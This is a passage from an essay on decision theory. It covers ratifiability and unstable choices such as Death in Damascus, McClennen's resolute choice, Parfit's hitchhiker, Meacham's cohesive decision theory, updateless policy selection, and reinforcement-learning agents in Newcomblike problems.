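Armendt thinks Egan's intuition comes from deliberating for one step and then stopping. Mary starts out inclined to shoot, infers that she probably has the lesion, and concludes that she should refrain. But if she takes another step, she infers from her decision to refrain that she probably doesn't have the lesion. Egan gives no reason for stopping after the first step. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) objects more generally to justifying claims about how to decide by appealing to verdicts about what to do.

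Armendt also thinks Mary needn't reach the point where the acts tie. She should do whatever is best given the beliefs she has when her deliberation ends, and it may end early because deliberating has drawbacks. If she can see that she is heading for a tie, his practical advice is to "just pick".

This explains why someone might waver, but the average payoffs also give Egan some support. People who shoot get −16.7 on average, and people who refrain get 0. A causal decision theorist will answer that if you made everybody shoot, the average would be 2. Sjölander complains that philosophers often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He measures a theory by how well a whole population would do if somebody made everyone follow it.

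Another explanation of the intuition is that people don't like risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which you start from an act's worst outcome and add the possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability. If the weight is the probability squared, shooting is worth −30 + 40 × 0.8², or −4.4, given Mary's initial beliefs. So she can refrain without giving up causal decision theory.

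With Joyce's numbers, however, this doesn't make refraining stable, because once Mary is confident that she will refrain, shooting is still worth about 5.9 after the adjustment for risk. Refraining does become stable with the payoffs Solomon uses for another of Egan's cases, in which a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Risk aversion can't make either choice stable in Death in Damascus, because both cities carry the same risk. Solomon describes the right response to pure instability as an open problem.

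### Does a rational act have to be ratifiable?

Harper, Weirich and Howard Sobel all wanted ratifiability to constrain rational choice. One argument for this, which Meacham attributes to Weirich and Reed Richter, is that it should generally be permissible to know what you are going to do before you do it. If Mary knows she is going to shoot, she can't also think shooting is best. Frank Arntzenius argues that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decision. Joyce replies that you only have to choose what looks best after taking in all the available evidence, and that in these cases you may foresee regret whatever you do.

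Plommer sides with Joyce because you can't have a duty to choose a ratifiable option when there isn't one. That argument works for Murder Lesion on his reading, but Gibbard's smoker does have a ratifiable option. Harper's rule requires the smoker to adopt p = 1/4, while Joyce's view permits anything. The best argument for 1/4 is that the smoker can know he has adopted it and still have no reason to change. But he has no reason to stick to it either, because by then smoking and refraining look just as good.

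Joyce's view also has a drawback. Arif Ahmed added a third option to Death in Damascus, a coin toss that Death can't predict. At Joyce's resting point, the man thinks each city equally likely to be safe, so the coin looks no better than just picking a city. Ahmed thinks the man should obviously use the coin and even pay for it, since people who toss it survive half the time and people who just pick almost always die. Solomon finds it plausible that the man should be indifferent, because the coin is as likely to increase his risk as to reduce it. But *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, treats Ahmed's case as a counterexample to causal decision theory.

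*Death in Damascus*, an entry on the Alignment Forum's wiki, describes a similar problem in which the man can lose money. While choosing a city, he can pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if he survives. The entry describes someone who doesn't update on his own choice, but someone who reaches Joyce's resting point and then picks could lose money the same way. At even odds the ticket looks worth $5.50, so he buys it. Once he has settled on a city, he expects to die there, and he will sell the ticket back for a cent.

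In 2019, Jack Spencer and Ian Wells responded to instability by ruling out methods that rely on quantities to which you lack "stable access", meaning roughly that their values shift as you make up your mind. The smoker's calculation relies on such a quantity, since the value of smoking falls from 1 to −3 as you become sure that you will smoke. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds the same flaw in causal expected utility, using a version of Newcomb's problem that includes insurance. However, ruling out a method doesn't give the smoker a replacement.

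Instability does more harm when the choice takes time to carry out. Meacham discusses a version of Death in Damascus by Richter, in which the man is in the desert halfway between the two cities, an hour's walk from each. Night will fall in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside then. He walks towards Aleppo until he begins to think that Death will be there, then turns back towards Damascus until he begins to think the same about Damascus. He keeps this up for about four hours, hungry and thirsty, and then heads for whichever city is nearer. He could have known at the start that this would happen, and he would have been better off choosing either city and walking straight there.

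## The rescued traveller: do plans made in advance pass the test?

To walk straight to either city, Richter's traveller would have to keep going even when the other started to look safer. McClennen believed that a rational person can stick to a plan like this, and he called someone who does so resolute.

### Ulysses without the ropes

*Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen 1993) introduces the idea with the story of Ulysses, who wants to sail home past the Sirens but expects to change his mind when he hears them sing. McClennen is interested in someone who stays in control of himself and learns nothing new, but drops the plan because he now prefers something else. He therefore sets aside the version in which the song overpowers Ulysses.

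A myopic Ulysses plans to sail past, hears the song and stops. A sophisticated Ulysses plans only what he predicts he will want to do when the time comes. Since he can't count on himself to sail past, he has his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute Ulysses sails past without ropes because that was his plan.

McClennen argues for resoluteness by pointing to the drawbacks of binding yourself to a plan. If you pay someone to carry out your plan for you, your later self loses money too, and would have been better off just carrying it out. You also lose some freedom, and you may be stuck if circumstances change. The economist Menahem Yaari had compared a person's earlier and later selves to two players in a game who can't cooperate, and who both do worse as a result. McClennen liked the comparison but thought that a rational person's selves could cooperate. He defended only plans that are better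 for both selves than the alternative, and he allowed people to abandon a plan if they learned something new about its outcomes.

Adrian Piper gives a numerical example in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*. Irene wants to diet but expects to give up, so she considers having her dentist wire her jaw shut.

| | Value to Irene when she plans | Value to Irene when she is hungry |
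|---|---|---|
| She sticks to the diet | 5 | 3 |
| The dentist wires her jaw shut | 4 | 1 |
| She abandons the diet | 1 | 5 |

Both Irenes prefer the diet to the wiring. But if she skips the dentist, the wiring is no longer an option, and the hungry Irene is choosing between 3 and 5. Piper suggests that she may stick to the diet out of gratitude and relief at having avoided the wiring. Those feelings might well sway a real person, but the numbers don't account for them.

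The principle that tells Irene to eat is called separability. It requires you to choose at each point as you would if you were facing the remaining options for the first time. Some defenders simply appeal to intuition, and McClennen replies that many people have the opposite intuition. He also points out that myopic people are usually criticised for doing worse than sophisticated ones, and by that standard sophisticated people should become resolute.

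This is a good argument for wanting to be resolute, but it may not show that the later act is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* retells a story of Derek Parfit's in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but we don't usually conclude that what he did while insane was rational too.

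Readers also disagree about what resoluteness is. McClennen often describes it as a capacity, which suggests an inner power to commit yourself. *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of Piper's book, calls McClennen's idea of commitment psychologically "thick". But resoluteness might instead consist of preferences that are sensitive to earlier plans. The chapter also quotes a footnote from McClennen's 1990 book that leaves open whether you could be guided by what you would have resolved to do if you had thought about it, which would require no earlier act of commitment.

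### A lift across the desert

Parfit also came up with the standard test case, now known as Parfit's hitchhiker. You are stranded in the desert with no money on you. A driver who is very good at predicting people will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him once you get there. Suppose rescue is worth 100 to you and the fare costs 1. MacIntosh (2022) describes the general type of case, in which you can gain only if you can commit yourself to an act that will leave you worse off and others can see that you have committed yourself.

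Gibbard didn't apply his test to cases like this, and nobody since seems to have applied his paper to resolute or updateless agents, so the following is an inference from the test.

Suppose you settle on a plan before the driver looks you over. If you plan to pay, you get 99. If you switched to a plan of refusing, he would notice and drive on, and you would get 0. So the plan to pay is self-ratifying. But once you are in town, the driver can't take back the lift. Paying then fails the test outright, because if you learn that you are going to pay, you expect 99 and could have 100 by keeping your money.

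| When you apply the test to paying | Paying | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| In the desert, before the driver judges you | 99 | 0 |
| In the desert, after he has judged you | 99 | 100 |
| In town | 99 | 100 |

The middle row matters because people often describe the driver as reading your character. If he goes by something you can no longer change, like a letter of reference from last year, his prediction is already fixed. If you learn that you will pay, you can infer that you'll get the lift, but the lift still doesn't depend on your plan. Paying then fails the test even in the desert, for the same reason that one-boxing fails it in Newcomb's problem.

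In the desert case, the plan to pay can pass the test even though its only act, paying, fails. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (2021), shows that this can't happen under certain assumptions. If a plan is best on the supposition that you will follow it, each act in it is still best when its turn comes. But Schwarz treats a plan as a list of acts and assumes that no relevant news arrives between them. In the desert, forming the plan gets you the lift, which the act of paying can't do.

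The hitchhiker's problem differs from the one that puzzled Gibbard. If you plan to toss a coin in matching pennies and expect your opponent to toss hers, you lose nothing by going through with it. Tossing is also consistent with separability, since you could reasonably choose it afresh, and you could use your earlier plan to break the tie. But the hitchhiker has to give up 1 that he could keep, and "I planned to" needs to be a much stronger reason to outweigh that loss than to break a tie.

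McClennen would probably answer that a sophisticated hitchhiker does worse. She knows she won't pay, so she stays in the desert unless she can arrange a guarantee. If a guarantee costs 5, she ends up with 94, and both her earlier and later selves would prefer 99. He discusses a game with much the same structure. Player A can settle for 3 each or give B a chance to cooperate. If B cooperates, A can then choose 4 each, or take 5 and leave B with 1. B won't cooperate because he expects A to take the 5, so A settles for 3. If B could be sure that A was resolute, they would get 4 each.

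In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, there isn't even a prediction like the driver's. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You'll have the money before it's time to drink. Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, but it's hard to intend to drink it when you know you'll have no reason to. McClennen's resolute person forms the intention and then drinks.

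### Speeding one day in eight

If you insist on choosing only strategies that ratify themselves, you can lose something even when one is available. Suppose that speeding on your way to work is worth 1 to you, and that driving slowly is worth 0. The police can read your policy, and if you speed with probability p, they arrange their patrols so that your expected fine for speeding is 4p. Speeding is then worth 1 − 4p, and your policy is worth

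p × (1 − 4p) = p − 4p².

The average is highest, at 1/16, when p is 1/8. The payoffs are the same as the reckless smoker's, but your choice of p can change the patrols, whereas the smoker couldn't change his genes by choosing 1/8.

The problem first arises when your randomizer tells you to drive slowly. The police have prepared for someone who speeds one day in eight, so speeding is worth 1/2 to you today. If you stick to your policy, you give up that 1/2 on seven mornings out of eight. But if you are the kind of person who always speeds anyway, the police will have predicted that too, and speeding will be worth −3.

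The smoker's p = 1/4 is the only policy you would never be tempted to leave. It is weakly self-ratifying but has an average value of 0, so if you insist on stability, you lose 1/16 a day.

On the other hand, the power to choose a whole plan at once can make you worse off. Schwarz adapts a case of Ahmed's in which one box contains $100 if a predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and a second box is empty. You can take one box, take both, or toss a coin whose result she can't foresee. You then bet on whether her prediction was right. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

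Schwarz argues that if you decide one step at a time, you should take one box and then bet that she was right, which gets you $125. But if you choose both steps together, that plan isn't ratifiable, because with $100 in the box you would get $175 by taking both boxes and betting that she was wrong. The only ratifiable plan is to toss the coin and bet that she was wrong, which is worth just $75 on average. It is only weakly self-ratifying, because if you knew you were going to toss the coin, taking one box for sure and making the same bet would also be worth $75 to you. Schwarz concludes that you shouldn't bind yourself here even if you can.

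### Satan's Apple and the Binding Principle

Binding would help the hitchhiker. If you had an extra option in the desert that irrevocably made you pay later, you would take it and get your 99. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that decision theory isn't at fault when rational people do badly only because they can't bind themselves.

Meacham discusses one of their examples, Satan's Apple. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, speeding up so that he makes infinitely many offers in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece makes the difference between a finite number and an infinite one, so she gains by accepting each piece, whatever she does about the others. She accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind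 herself, she could take the first hundred pieces and stay in Eden.

The general claim, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that a theory's bad results don't count against it if they arise only for people who can't bind themselves. He distinguishes binding from willpower, by which he means the ability to make a plan and invariably carry it out. Willpower wouldn't help Eve if she follows standard decision theory, because under that theory she should still accept the next piece. This suggests that McClennen needs to change the theory of rational choice, not just recommend more willpower.

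The principle also affects Gibbard and Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. You should take both boxes under causal decision theory, and also under its main rival, evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good things are likely to be given that you do it. The predictor will have foreseen this, so followers of either theory tend to find only $1,000. People who would leave the $1,000 whatever they saw tend to find the million in the other box. They are in much the same position as the hitchhiker in town, since they can see that they already have the million and would lose nothing by also taking the $1,000.

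An evidential decision theorist who thought about this beforehand would want to follow some other rule. In Meacham's terms, evidential decision theory is not always self-recommending. A rule is self-recommending if the strategies its followers carry out are, judged in advance by that rule, among the best. Gibbard's test applies to a strategy, not to the rule you used to choose it. Causal decision theory isn't always self-recommending either, and Satan's Apple is a case where it fails. Meacham excludes cases in which you expect to forget things, change your values or break the rule.

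If you accept the Binding Principle, you can excuse both failures. An evidential decision theorist would bind herself before seeing the boxes if she could. But if the predictor made the prediction before a causal decision theorist was born, he would still see no point in binding himself to one box, because he can't affect the prediction, just as the hitchhiker can't affect last year's letter.

Meacham rejects the principle because a problem with binding options is a different problem from the original one, as he also says about adding a coin to Death in Damascus. He agrees that we shouldn't blame a theory for results that no theory could avoid. But he thinks that other rules can avoid these. One is his own cohesive decision theory, which tells you to do what you would have bound yourself to do. Take every complete strategy S, which assigns an act to each decision you might face, and work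 out

CoEU(S) = Σ c₀(w : S) × u₀(w).

Here u₀(w) is how much you initially valued the possible world w, and c₀(w : S) is how likely you initially thought w was, supposing that you follow S. You then do whatever the best strategy prescribes for the situation you are in. If your plan could influence the driver, you pay him, even if you never made a plan.

The obvious objection is that you should act on what you believe now. Meacham replies that a strategy can include different actions depending on what you've learned, so your evidence still counts. He adds that an objector who simply assumes it's rational to maximize expected utility by your current beliefs is assuming the theory in dispute. That seems fair, but we then have to compare the theories by what they recommend, and some of his recommendations are strange. Under his theory, an alcoholic should go to the bar even if she expects to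 drink there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home. McClennen admits that the case for resoluteness is weaker for people who doubt their own capacity for rational choice.

### Choosing a policy before the evidence

Updateless policy selection is closely related to cohesive decision theory. You choose a whole policy by its value before the evidence arrives, then follow it whatever the evidence shows. Abram Demski defends it in *Coherent Care*, using a transparent-box case in which you can see that the large box is empty. He says you should still leave the money in the small box, because people who would leave it find the large box full.

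This goes further than McClennen does. In a case called counterfactual mugging, which Demski mentions, a predictor tosses a fair coin. In the usual version, if it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicted that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. After tails, paying gets you nothing, whereas the hitchhiker got a lift, so your later self does no better by keeping to the policy.

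Critics of updateless theories, such as Will MacAskill, think that although paying may be the best policy, that doesn't settle which act is best once you're in town. Demski replies that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't set them against each other. He also prefers to judge a decision procedure as a designer would, by how well it does in the problem. By that standard, paying wins by 99 to 0. But a critic could agree that a designer should build someone who pays and still think that this person makes a mistake in town, just as Parfit's man was right to take the drug even though it made him act irrationally.

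Demski concedes that his approach needs some starting beliefs to rate a policy in advance, and that it isn't clear what these should be, or even which mathematical truths they should include. Causal and evidential decision theory need only your present beliefs.

The rule that McClennen ridiculed, which rates each policy by what would happen once others had foreseen it, can also fail when other people use it too. It works for the hitchhiker because the driver responds to the hitchhiker's plan and isn't trying to make the hitchhiker respond to his. In chicken, two drivers who both used the rule would crash.

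### Programs that learn by trial and error

A computer program can end up choosing only ratifiable policies even if no one designed it to. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that estimate the value of each act from experience and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In these problems, rewards depend on the program's policy as well as on its acts. If the program settles on a policy, its estimates will reflect the rewards available under that policy. It then compares acts as Jeffrey's test does, and would move towards any other act that looked better. Bell and colleagues prove that if the estimates become accurate and the program eventually stops choosing acts that look worse, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy.

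This can be very costly. In one of their examples, the first act always pays 1 more than the second, but both payoffs fall by 100 × (p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of the first act. The best policy is p = 0.505, which is worth about 0.5. Since the first act always looks better, though, the only ratifiable policy is p = 1, which is worth −24. (Bell and colleagues also define a "weakly ratifiable" policy, but this has nothing to do with Gibbard's ties between a strategy and its rivals. They mean that the acts the program actually uses are equally good, even if an unused act would be better.)

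In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a program that compares whole policies instead. When it can't assign probabilities to its hypotheses, it rates each policy by its worst expected result. They tested it on a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor's accuracy is α, switching from two boxes to one raises your chance of the $10 by 2α − 1 and costs you $1, so it's worth doing when α is above 0.55. The program consistently chose the better policy both above and below that threshold. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

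They tested learning separately, in a problem without a predictor. The cautious program chose repeatedly between two options, and in dangerous worlds the option with the usually higher reward could also lose it 1,000. When 99% of worlds were dangerous, the cautious program had a catastrophe rate of 4%. A standard program had the same rate if it started with the correct estimate of how many worlds were dangerous, but a rate of 65% if it started with an estimate of 1%. When 99% of worlds were safe, the cautious program typically fell 39.6 short of the best possible total, compared with 0.4 for the standard program.
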